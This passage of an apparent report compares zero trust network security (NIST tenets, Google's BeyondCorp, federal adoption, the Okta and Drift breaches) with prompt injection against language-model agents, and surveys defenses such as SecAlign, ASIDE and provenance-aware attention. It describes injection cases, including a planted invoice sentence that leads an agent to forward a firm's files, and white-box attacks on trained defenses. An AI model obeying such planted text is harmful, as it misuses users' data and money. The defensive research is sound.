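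His remedy was to "stop trusting packets as if they were people". A packet contains claims about its origin, which may be false, and no information about the sender's intentions. He therefore recommended that companies protect every resource the same way wherever a request comes from, give people only the access their work requires, and inspect and log both internal and external traffic. The model still admits people based on an identity they assert, so it narrows trust and adds monitoring but does not eliminate trust entirely.

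His evidence that insiders are a major threat is thin. He lists 26 breaches by malicious insiders from the first half of 2010, but one of them, at Citigroup, accounts for about 96 percent of the people affected. The list contains no outside attacks for comparison. Forrester's 2013 paper cites a survey in which insiders caused more breaches than outsiders, but that count includes accidents, and Forrester was promoting its own model. But the argument against automatic trust doesn't depend on what share of breaches insiders cause, since an outsider who takes over an employee's computer has the same advantages as an insider.

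### Why organizations kept their firewalls

In 2013 the Jericho Forum declared its work done. Dobson and Hietala (2013) called de-perimeterisation an established "fact" across business, citing cloud computing and employees' use of their own devices. They meant that work now crossed company borders. Firewalls remained in use at those borders, and the *Commandments* had said that they could continue to provide basic protection.

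The main argument for firewalls is that they take less work than securing every machine. AT&T would have had to find and repair hundreds of machines to get the protection against the worm that it got from one well-kept gateway. A firewall also protects machines whose owners have forgotten about them. Ranum (1992), in *A Network Firewall*, considered it unacceptable to connect a corporate network to the internet without one. But Cheswick's gateway slowed file transfers and did not support every service that employees wanted, though most seemed content with it.

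A firewall makes a network harder to attack from outside, even if it does nothing about intruders already inside. The mistake was to assume that anyone who got past it had good intentions. Cheswick didn't assume this. He kept scanning the internal machines for holes and warned that employees could bring in infected programs. Forrester's design for a zero trust network put a device with firewall functions at the center and gave each group of resources a small perimeter. Rose and colleagues expected most organizations to use a mix of zero trust and perimeter defense.

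### The same failures in a model's context

Each of these network failures has a counterpart in a model's context. Forged addresses and false lookup records mislead the receiver about where something came from. A taken-over machine, lateral movement and an insider's abuse of access all involve real locations, so their counterparts would cause trouble even for a model that recognized every role correctly.

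| Failure in a network | Counterpart in a model's context |
|---|---|
| A packet carries a forged source address | Text in a tool result imitates the user or the model's own reasoning |
| A lookup returns a name that the attacker chose | A line in an email's body passes for the real sender field |
| An intruder takes over a trusted machine | An attacker alters a page that the user told the agent to follow |
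| The intruder moves on to other machines | The harness copies the attacker's text into a subagent's user message or a lasting memory |
| An insider abuses valid access | Someone with access to a system prompt or tool description changes it for their own ends |

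## How a zero trust architecture decides on a request

To stop an intruder who is using a legitimate machine inside the network, an organization has to judge each request by more than its location. In their NIST guide to doing this, Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organization assumes an attacker has already entered. A zero trust architecture is the organization's plan for applying these ideas, and it covers components, work processes and access policies.

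A subject, which is a combination of a user, an application and a device, asks for access to a resource, such as a file, a database or a printer. An employee on a company laptop and the same employee on a borrowed tablet are different subjects, so the system can treat them differently.

### Three principles from 1975

Much of this is older than the term zero trust. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for designing secure systems. Least privilege means giving each program or person only the access its task needs. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it, so a forgotten rule locks out a user, who complains, instead of causing a leak that nobody notices.

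Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege among the staples of security practice but says that complete mediation "failed to thrive". Perimeter defense is an example of incomplete mediation, because a firewall at the border doesn't check requests between machines inside the network.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues turn the idea of zero trust into seven tenets, which in plain words are:

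1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection.
2. The organization secures all communication, wherever it comes from. A request from the office has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. The system grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes account of the user, the application and the state of the device, and sometimes of behavior and circumstances such as the time of day.
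5. The organization monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them automatically.
6. The system checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps reassessing them afterwards.
7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues accept that an organization may not fully reach these ideals. They also allow a policy to use location as evidence. It may refuse requests from overseas addresses, for instance, but it may not grant access because of location alone.

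The definition refers to decisions per request, but under the third tenet the system grants access per session and may have checked the subject only "sometime recently". An intruder who takes over an open session, as intruders did in the attacks of 1995, could therefore use that session's access until the next check.

### Why the trusted area should be small

An implicit trust zone is the area behind a checkpoint where the system trusts everyone without further checks. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have gone through security mingle with staff and aircraft crew. With perimeter defense, the implicit trust zone is the whole internal network.

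A smaller zone limits the damage from a wrong decision. If one gateway protects 200 applications, an intruder who gets past it can try all 200, but if each application has its own gateway, one mistake exposes only one application. Rose and colleagues stress that smaller zones also allow more specific rules. A checkpoint can't apply any policy to a request that has already passed it, so a single gateway for 200 applications needs a rule that suits them all. At an airport, staff at each gate check boarding passes for one flight, so a passenger who has cleared security can still board only the flight on their pass.

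Some resources can't have their own gateway. An old database, for example, may be unable to communicate with one, so the organization may have to put a single gateway in front of an entire data center. People who get through it may then see resources they have no right to use.

### From request to session

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. When an employee opens an application on a company laptop, the request takes this path:

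1. Software on the laptop sends the request to an enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the application. The application accepts no connections by any other route.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine runs a trust algorithm, a procedure that weighs the available information and grants or denies access. It logs the decision.
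4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues any credentials the session needs and configures the enforcement point to open a connection. Otherwise the connection stays closed.
5. The enforcement point monitors the session. The policy administrator can pause it until the employee proves her identity again, or end it when the work is finished, the time runs out or an alarm goes off.

The decision and enforcement points exchange messages on a control plane, a set of connections that ordinary devices and applications can't reach directly. The organization's work traffic travels on a separate data plane, but a language model's context has no such separation.

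In 2020, no single vendor sold all the components needed for a zero trust architecture. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 working examples that NIST and 24 collaborators built from commercial products.

### How the trust algorithm weighs a request

The trust algorithm draws on the request itself, a database of users and their privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the requirements of the resource, and reports about current attacks. Rose and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm gives each input a weight and compares the result with a threshold for that resource. In the simplest version, with input values *xᵢ*, weights *wᵢ* and threshold *θ*, it works like this:

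> Grant access if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* > *θ*

Scores are more flexible. A middling score might let someone read a file but not change it. However, strong evidence on one input can make up for weak evidence on another, so an intruder with a stolen company laptop might be granted access despite connecting at an odd hour.

Algorithms also differ in whether they consider earlier requests. Suppose an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and one day opens more than 100. An algorithm that judges each request separately would approve them all, since each is within the employee's role. A contextual algorithm, which takes recent history into account, could raise an alarm. An intruder who copied 25 records a day would be harder to spot, because that is a normal number for the employee. A contextual algorithm might have exposed Philip Cummings's credit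 report scheme.

Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the organization's systems can support them. They warn that repeated demands for authentication make a system hard to use, and that a new system will probably refuse some legitimate requests until administrators adjust its settings.

### Google's BeyondCorp

Google started building a system of this kind, called BeyondCorp, ten years before the NIST guide appeared. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the project to 2010, the year Google disclosed the Operation Aurora intrusion. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), Google concluded from the attack that it could no longer trust traditional network controls. Mobile devices and cloud services were also making the perimeter harder to enforce (Ward and Beyer, 2014, *BeyondCorp*). Google decided to do without a privileged internal network and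 move its company applications to the internet.

The decision depends heavily on the device. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory of devices that combines information from more than 15 sources and takes in about three million changes a day. Automatic checks supply some of this information, such as the operating system version and the result of the last security scan. Staff enter the rest, such as the device's assigned owner.

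A program called the Trust Inferer uses this record to place each device in a trust tier, and each resource requires a minimum tier. A device that lacks a few minor patches may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch can reach only the services that repair it, and Google can shut out a stolen device completely. Higher tiers require more frequent checks that the user is present, so keeping a device in the lowest tier that an employee's work allows is also more convenient for the employee.

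*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail the Access Proxy, the enforcement point for web applications. The proxy identifies the user and the device, then gets a decision from a central Access Control Engine. The central rules are fairly coarse, such as a ban on submitting program code from low-tier devices. Individual applications make the finer decisions, such as whether a certain user may modify a certain record.

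### A payment request with concrete values

Suppose the firm in the invoice case has a system like BeyondCorp, with tiers from 1 to 4, and its payment application requires tier 3. At 10:14, the employee opens the application on her laptop in a café to pay the printing company's $1,840 invoice herself.

The application's web address leads to the proxy. The laptop presents a certificate, a digital identity document, and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The identity provider, the service that verifies users, checks her password and a code from her phone and reports that she belongs to the accounts group. According to the inventory, the laptop has an encrypted disk and all current patches, so it is in tier 3. The Access Control Engine checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

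| Rule | 10:14, laptop in tier 3 | 14:02, laptop in tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deny users whose access the firm has revoked | no match | no match |
| 2. Deny the payment application to devices below tier 3 | no match | match: denied |
| 3. Allow the accounts group to use the payment application | match: allowed | not reached |
| 4. Deny everything else | not reached | not reached |

The proxy removes her login credentials, so that the payment application can't reuse them, and adds the laptop's tier to the request. The proxy and the application prove their identities to each other, and the proxy sends the request over an encrypted connection. An outsider therefore can't forge the tier label, so the application can rely on it. The application then applies its own rule, which lets her approve payments of up to $5,000, and accepts the payment.

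At 14:00, a scan finds that the laptop lacks a patch for a critical flaw, and the Trust Inferer lowers the laptop to tier 1. Two minutes later, she tries to pay another invoice and the proxy refuses, even though she is back in the office. In Google's system, such a change usually reaches the gateways in less than a second, although some data sources can add several minutes.

None of these rules concerns the contents of the invoice. If an attacker had changed the account number in it, the payment at 10:14 would still have passed every check.

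### How Google moved its devices

Applications that relied on direct access to Google's servers would have stopped working on the new network. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, explain how Google moved in stages to avoid this:

1. Google installed certificates on its devices and set up the network equipment to check them. A new policy server chose a network for each device, at first only in an audit mode that compared its choices with the existing ones. Google put it in charge once the differences were few.
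2. Google built a restricted network in its final form, on which devices could reach servers only through gateways. It then moved devices there instead of gradually tightening the old network.
3. A program on each device logged any traffic that the restricted network would have blocked. Devices whose traffic complied moved automatically. Within a year, this process had moved more than half of them.
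4. Google reversed the default. Site by site, it moved all devices except those of people whose jobs depended on applications that still didn't comply.

Google took years to fully deploy the certificate checks alone, and several more to deploy the trust tiers. New devices started on the privileged network until the last stage, so Google began denying access by default only at the end of the migration. Google also had an unusual advantage, because most of its heavily used applications already ran in a web browser. Design software that depended on shared network drives needed special solutions.

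The simulations also revealed services that were still running although Google had supposedly shut them down. Google allowed temporary exceptions for services that could not yet comply. Osborn and colleagues report that each exception had a named owner and an expiration date that software enforced. The exceptions made the system more complex and its refusals harder to explain to employees.

### What the system still has to trust

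BeyondCorp has to trust the components that make the decision, even though it doesn't trust the network. If the identity provider authenticates an attacker as an employee, the policy engine applies that employee's permissions to the attacker.

The policy engine can put a new rule into effect quickly, whether or not the rule is correct. Cittadini and colleagues describe how Google responded to a flaw in third-party plugins that came with its Chrome browser. Google wrote a rule that redirected outdated browsers to a page with update instructions, and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. Tests catch the obvious mistakes in rules, but some errors of logic get through, so engineers need to be able to undo a change quickly.

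The device record can be wrong too. Osborn and colleagues found that typing errors and parts swapped during repairs corrupted records, sometimes merging two devices into one. Bad data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their applications. But the inventory also limits the damage from a stolen certificate-issuing key. An attacker with Google's key could make a new certificate, but the system wouldn't trust it until the inventory listed it. The inventory is therefore more critical than the key. In an emergency, a very small group of maintainers can restore an earlier version of the inventory, so Google has to trust them as well.

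### Threats that remain

Rose and colleagues list seven threats to a zero trust architecture.

| Threat | What could happen | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion of the decision process | An administrator changes the rules without approval, or an attacker takes over the policy administrator | Log and audit every change |
| Denial of service | An attack or outage cuts off the decision point, and work stops | Run copies in several places |
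| Stolen credentials and insiders | Someone with a valid account misuses the access it has | Require a second factor and look for unusual behavior |
| Limited visibility | Encrypted traffic hides an attack | Analyze where and when traffic flows |
| Stored network information | Logs and policies show an attacker which accounts are worth stealing | Restrict access to them as tightly as possible |
| Proprietary formats | An organization can't easily leave a provider that has a security problem | Consider the cost of switching before buying |
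| Automated software in administration | Software makes wrong decisions, or an attacker manipulates it | Review and correct wrong decisions regularly |

The last threat resembles prompt injection, although Rose and colleagues were writing in 2020 about artificial intelligence and other software that manages network security. They warn that an attacker may "induce or coerce" such software to "perform some task that the attacker is not privileged to perform". The software may also need to pass weaker authentication than a person, such as a single secret key instead of a password and a second factor. They suggest a review to address wrong decisions, but offer no specific remedy for manipulation.

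Stronger authentication would help against an attacker who impersonates the software, but not against one who tricks the real software. If the invoice agent obeyed the planted sentence, it would use its own valid credentials to forward the firm's files. An enforcement point that checked only the agent's identity would allow this, but a rule that denied it access to those files during a payment would stop it.

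## What organizations gained and failed to gain from zero trust

The US government's attempt to adopt zero trust has the fullest public record, because the government set deadlines and its auditors checked progress. Companies publish less, and many of the available figures come from firms that sell security products.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 directed federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed in January 2022 with memo M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022). The memo gave agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 (September 30, 2024) to meet goals in five areas, which come from the maturity model of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The model's 2023 version rates an agency in each area as traditional,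 initial, advanced or optimal.

| Area | Main goals for September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Staff sign in through accounts that the agency manages centrally, with a method that resists phishing |
| Devices | The agency has a complete inventory of its devices and can respond to incidents on them |
| Networks | The agency encrypts internal web traffic and address lookups, and starts dividing its network into isolated parts |
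| Applications | The agency treats every application as if it were connected to the internet, and tests it accordingly |
| Data | The agency sorts data by how much protection it needs and monitors access to sensitive data |

Young rejected some common second factors, including one-time codes and phone prompts, because a fake login page can trick an employee into entering the code or approving the prompt. An attacker can automate this cheaply. Agencies had to switch to methods such as smart cards, which don't give the attacker anything to reuse.

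The memo is also stricter about location than the NIST guide. Rose and colleagues let a policy use location as evidence, but Young told agencies not to treat a request from any network as less risky than one from the public internet.

NIST published the final version of its collection of working examples, by Borchert and colleagues, in June 2025, nine months after the deadline. Drafts had been public since 2022.

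### Where the agencies stood in 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compared the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected guidance from OMB and NIST. As of August 2026, nearly two years after the deadline, five agencies' plans addressed all of that guidance, and the other 17 did not. Officials gave several reasons, including too little staff and money.

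Bracken (2026) reports in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that 20 of the 22 agencies had fully developed plans. Only 13 had fully documented how far zero trust had progressed in their most important systems, while six had done so in part and three not at all. Bracken's title overstates the result, because GAO assessed plans and other documents, not how well the agencies' systems withstood attacks, and an agency's security could be better or worse than its documents suggest.

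Some of the gaps affect security as well as paperwork. GAO told several agencies, including the Departments of Education and Energy, to finish identifying the actors in their systems. An agency can't write sensible access rules for users and programs it doesn't know about.

Federal employees had expected faster progress. In a survey of 300 federal employees, reported by Security Magazine, 63 percent said their agency would meet the 2024 requirements on time or early, and 92 percent were confident in their agency's defenses. Yet half said they had trouble identifying which technologies they needed.

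The Defense Department gave itself until the end of fiscal year 2027 to reach what it calls the target level, which consists of 91 of the 152 activities in its zero trust strategy. Lopez (2025), in *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*, reports that as of February 2025 the department had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities across its 58 components.

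The deadline covers ordinary office and data systems. The department's zero trust office gave later dates for operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment: about 2030 for the target level and about 2033 for the advanced level (Resnick, 2025, *Zero Trust Sprint Update*). The department's inspector general had found that policies for operational technology and weapon systems were unfinished. *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (DoD OIG, 2025) examined 11 component plans and found that four lacked required elements, partly because officials first had to find out what equipment they had.

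The 2027 deadline still stood in November 2026. That month, the agency that runs much of the department's network infrastructure was still looking for a company to prototype a new identity system, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. A component that links the military services' separate systems caused "severe latency", and the existing system couldn't reassess users' attributes dynamically, as it would need to do to make the kind of access decisions that NIST describes.

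### Partial coverage and old systems

The research firm Gartner (2024) announced that 63 percent of organizations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. It had surveyed 303 security leaders, all from organizations that had started implementing zero trust or planned to. If the 63 percent refers to this group, it overstates worldwide adoption, because the sample left out organizations with no such plans.

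Only 16 percent of respondents said their zero trust strategy would cover at least three quarters of their organization's systems. Gartner concluded that a typical strategy covers half or less of an organization's systems and reduces overall risk by a quarter or less. The risk figure is an analyst's estimate, and the announcement doesn't explain how Gartner measured risk. The most common main reason for pursuing zero trust, given by 56 percent, was that others called it best practice. This suggests that many organizations adopted it without a specific problem in mind.

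Old systems are one reason for the gaps. A program from the 1980s may verify a password when a user logs in and then accept every command until the user logs out. It cannot check each command with a policy decision point, and changing it may require programmers who know a language that few people still use. In 2019, the federal government singled out ten such systems for replacement. According to FedScoop, seven of them, between 23 and 59 years old, were still running in 2025. GAO warned that without full plans, the replacement projects were more likely to fail and leave vulnerable systems in use for longer.

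Putting a modern gateway in front of an old system helps, but the system still can't distinguish between commands once a user is through the gateway. Young allowed another stopgap, software that issues short-lived credentials for systems that agencies can't easily modernize, but warned against routinely using it in place of modernization. In 2026, the chief information officer of one defense agency said agencies would need a hybrid, MeriTalk reports. Her agency has to give access to about 1.4 million users, including retirees and family members who can't use the military's standard identity card.

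Organizations can also leave newer tools only partly implemented. In a federal program meant to support zero trust, officials from 21 of 23 agencies told GAO they had not fully implemented the capabilities for network security and data protection. Several blamed a lack of guidance.

### What it costs to run

In Gartner's survey, 62 percent of organizations expected zero trust to raise their costs and 41 percent expected to need more staff. Thirty-five percent had run into a failure that disrupted the work. Gartner presents this last figure as reassuring ("only 35%"), but a one-in-three chance of disruption would worry many managers.

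Operating the finished system is difficult too. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's cyber defense command, said in November 2026 that it "is a dream" to give a military command a complex zero trust system and expect its staff to run it properly without training. He also warned that the military had to simplify its networks before it could safely automate changes to them (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

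For ordinary employees, the main drawback is interruptions. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from an association of security professionals, argues that frequent news of attacks has made people more willing to accept login prompts and narrower access, but it offers no data for this. Burdensome rules can also make security worse. In a well-known example, many organizations used to force employees to change their passwords regularly and include special characters, and people responded by choosing weaker passwords. Young ordered agencies to drop both requirements within a year.

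### Kindervag's defense

Many vendors market zero trust as a product. Okta, which provides login services, says in an advertisement titled *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* that agencies can "quickly accomplish" the memo's three identity goals with its products. An agency could meet those goals and still have an undivided network and a 40-year-old payment system.

In *Zero Trust at 15*, Kindervag (2025) replies that zero trust is a strategy: "You don't buy it; you build it." He advises organizations to start with less important systems and protect one small group of resources at a time. In his view, projects fail when managers try to cover everything at once or adopt zero trust only to satisfy auditors. Federal deadlines that cover whole agencies make both mistakes more likely.

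He also disagrees with the government's emphasis on identity. He considers segmentation the foundation, which means dividing a network into small parts with a checkpoint for each, because without it there is nowhere to enforce a rule. He works for Illumio, which sells segmentation software, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But the argument is sound within limits, because if an employee's account has access to everything, verifying the employee more carefully doesn't restrict what an intruder can do after taking over the account.

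Calling zero trust a strategy makes it hard to test, because its supporters can explain any failure as poor execution. Kindervag makes it even harder by rejecting risk calculations because he considers attacks certain. Even if he is right, an organization with a limited budget needs to know which protection prevents the most damage. A fair test would be whether intruders reach fewer systems in organizations that have followed his advice.

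### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

Two incidents show what happens when an attacker has credentials that the system accepts.

In autumn 2023, an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, a company that thousands of organizations rely on to verify their employees when they log in. According to Okta, the intruder used the password of a service account (an account for software), probably obtained through an employee's personal Google account. Customers had uploaded recordings of browser traffic to the support system so that Okta could diagnose faults. Some recordings contained session tokens, which a browser presents after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The intruder obtained files from 134 customers and used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them.

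One of the five, the security company BeyondTrust, allowed access to its Okta administration page only from devices it managed. This rule stopped the intruder at first, but it didn't cover Okta's programming interface, where the same token worked. The intruder used the interface to create a new account, which BeyondTrust noticed and disabled.

Cloudflare, another of the five, sells zero trust products and uses them itself. It replaced thousands of credentials after the breach but overlooked four, which an intruder used in November to get into its internal wiki, bug tracker and some of its source code. Cloudflare reported that its access controls kept the intruder from going further and that the attack didn't affect customer data. It had a commercial reason to credit its own products, though it brought in an outside firm to investigate. If the account is accurate, zero trust didn't keep the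 intruder out but did limit the damage.

The 2025 case involved no human login. Drift is a sales chatbot made by Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a provider of customer databases. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act in another on a customer's behalf. Attackers broke into Salesloft's code repository, moved from there to Drift's cloud systems, and stole the tokens. Google's security researchers found that between August 8 and 18, the attackers used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The theft affected more than 700 organizations, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, all of which sell zero trust products.

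A second login factor could not have helped, because software presents its token without anyone logging in. The requests to Salesforce appeared to come from an approved program with a valid token and permission to read the data. Tighter permissions or an alarm for bulk copying might have limited the theft, and both are part of zero trust as NIST describes it. The victims had evidently not applied them strictly enough to a chatbot.

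Okta was also a target, but the stolen token didn't work there because Okta allowed access to its Salesforce data only from approved network addresses, and the attackers' address wasn't approved. The location check stopped an attack that a credential check alone would have let through. An approved address was still no use without a token, so location was only an additional reason to refuse access, and the case doesn't vindicate the old trust in location. An organization that followed the federal memo too literally and ignored location entirely would lose this protection.

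### One system that decides for all

The Okta breach also shows the risk of relying on a single identity provider, since an attacker who controls the provider doesn't need to break into the systems that depend on it. The Pentagon's request for a new identity system, as quoted by Mitchell, calls the system "the foundational gateway that governs all downstream security decisions".

Young nonetheless had good reason to tell agencies to use as few identity systems as practical. A large agency can promptly close a departing employee's accounts only if it manages them in one place.

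Suppose a firm has 200 applications, each with its own login system, and each system has a 1 percent chance per year of being breached, independently of the others. The firm should expect to lose two applications a year, and the chance of losing at least one is about 87 percent. If all 200 share one login provider that also has a 1 percent chance per year of being breached, the expected loss is still two applications a year, but it comes from a 1 percent chance of losing all 200 at once. Centralizing reduces the expected loss only if the shared provider is more secure than the separate systems were. It often will be, since one expert team can maintain it, but it is also a more attractive target.

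### Does zero trust reduce breaches?

The best-known figures come from companies that sell zero trust products. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2021 put the average cost of a breach at $5.04 million in organizations without zero trust and $3.28 million, or 35 percent less, in those with a mature deployment. The report covers only organizations that had suffered a breach, so it can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches. Organizations with mature deployments probably also have more security staff and newer equipment, which could explain some or all of the difference.

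In the same year, Forrester estimated that Microsoft's zero trust products returned 92 percent on the investment and halved the chance of a breach. Microsoft paid for the study, and the estimates describe a hypothetical company based on interviews with Microsoft customers.

None of the independent sources compares the number or cost of breaches before and after adoption. GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general examined plans, and the Defense Department counts completed activities. A convincing study would follow similar organizations that adopted zero trust at different times and record how often intruders got in and how many systems they reached.

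Individual breaches are hard to interpret without such a comparison. In November 2026, hackers were found to have entered Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, cites experts who saw the breach as a sign that zero trust is a moving target rather than an end state. But Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, could not establish who the hackers were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything. Until those facts are known, the breach is not evidence for or against zero trust.

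The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on its logic and on incidents like Cloudflare's. Narrow permissions probably limit the damage from an intrusion, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Four predictions to test on agents

Researchers can run the missing comparison on language model agents far more easily than on government departments, because they can repeat the same attack thousands of times and change only one condition. Whatever the comparison would show for networks, organizations' experience with zero trust suggests four predictions about the invoice agent.

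1. **Narrow permissions reduce damage more than they reduce deception.** Researchers could run the same planted sentences against an agent that can open all the firm's files and against one that can open only the invoice and the supplier's record. The model should try to obey about equally often, but the second agent should leak far less. The test should also count how many genuine invoices each agent manages to pay.
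2. **Attackers move to whatever the checks don't cover.** If a check covers the mail tool but not a subagent or a stored memory, an attacker who can adapt should soon find the open route, as the intruder at BeyondTrust did.
3. **Checking the agent's identity stops almost no injected actions.** A deceived agent's credentials are as valid as the stolen Drift tokens were. A check that also considers the task and the recipient should stop many more.
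4. **A shared checker turns one error into many.** Researchers could corrupt a single entry in the record that all the checks consult, such as the printing company's account number, and count how many wrong payments pass. If separate checks draw on separate records, fewer should.

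## Building source labels into the model

Narrow permissions limit what a deceived agent can do. Researchers have also tried to make the model harder to deceive by labeling each piece of text with its source in a form that outsiders can't type.

### Attention has no term for source

Language models combine information from different tokens through a calculation called attention. When a model processes token *i*, it computes a score for each earlier token *j*, and a higher score means that it takes in more information from *j*. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score in simplified form as

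> *aᵢⱼ* = *hᵢ* · *hⱼ* / √*d*

Here *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the hidden states of the two tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The formula has no term for who wrote either token, so the source affects the score only if earlier layers have inferred it from the role labels or the style and stored it in the hidden states.

The model's starting point doesn't contain the source either. It first converts each token into an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and the word "forward" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, use this to derive a limit. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for inferring a text's source from the model's internal numbers is

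> *P* = ½ (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5 percent of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defense within such a model can guarantee protection from prompt injection. But they assume, rather than prove, that the distributions overlap in the deeper layers. They also exempt designs that enforce separation, such as a hard mask that stops attention to certain tokens, or a program outside the model that authorizes its actions.

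### Reserved tokens with training

The earliest of these methods mark only the boundaries of untrusted text. *StruQ* (2024) separates the instructions from the data with reserved tokens. A filter removes these tokens from outside text, so an attacker can't end the data section early. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to ignore instructions in that section.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the tokens and the filter but changes the training. Each training example contains a planted instruction and two answers, and the model learns to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the planted one. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refines this training by planting instructions at random positions and using answers the model wrote itself.

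Both methods reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) tested them against white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's weights. The researchers searched for words that draw the model's attention to the planted instruction, and succeeded in 75 percent of cases against a SecAlign version of Mistral and 57 percent against one of Llama 3. They concede that real attackers often know less about the model.

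### Labels on every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that when labels mark the boundaries, only a few tokens carry the signal, so it probably weakens over a long document. They instead add a learned vector to every token's embedding, with one vector each for system text, user text, data and the model's output. This improved average robustness by up to 18.68 percentage points. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second learned vector for each role.

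Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found that this signal fades inside the network. A probe could identify data tokens perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers it did about as well as on an ordinary model. They rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees instead. The software splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair as follows:

> (*x*, *y*) → (−*y*, *x*)

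A rotation preserves the relationships among the data tokens, so the model can still use what it has learned about their meaning. It adds no parameters, though the model needs fine-tuning to adapt to it. The probe remained more accurate in later layers than with segment embeddings. Although the model was not trained on attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark, but only from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. A model can thus have clear information about the source of a text and still follow instructions it should ignore.

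In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) add a separate source vector at every layer, so the signal doesn't have to persist from the input through all the layers. This requires about 400,000 extra parameters for an eight-billion-parameter model. They compared three kinds of label under the same preference training. The table shows the percentage of white-box attacks that succeeded.

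| Model | Reserved tokens | Segment embeddings | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The attacks only tried to make the model print a certain word in a single exchange, which is much simpler than an agent's work. The position gap that Wang and colleagues tested also signals every token's source through its place in the sequence.

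### Provenance-Aware Transformers

Zhang and colleagues go further and change the attention score itself. In their design, the application gives every token one of four source levels:

| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | the operator's system prompt |
| 1 | the model's own earlier output |
| 2 | the user, and other content that the application trusts |
| 3 | outside content that the application doesn't trust |

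Each level *r* has a learned embedding, *E*ₒᵣ(*r*), which the model adds to the ordinary embedding *E*ₜₒₖ of a token *tᵢ*:

> *xᵢ* = *E*ₜₒₖ(*tᵢ*) + *α* *E*ₒᵣ(*rᵢ*)

The learned scale *α* starts at 0.1. The network rescales this sum in its next step, which could make the source signal too weak if the token embeddings grow during training. *α* can increase during training to compensate.

The main protection is a bias *b* that depends on the levels of both tokens:

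> *aᵢⱼ* = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*dₖ* + *b*(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*)

Here *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are vectors the model computes from the hidden states for the comparison, and *dₖ* is the number of entries in each. The bias comes from a table of 16 learned numbers. The numbers for the model's own tokens and for user tokens attending to untrusted text start out strongly negative. User tokens need this bias because a user message that came after an email could otherwise take in information from the planted sentence and pass it to the model's own tokens. The system prompt doesn't need it because it comes first, and tokens attend only to earlier ones.

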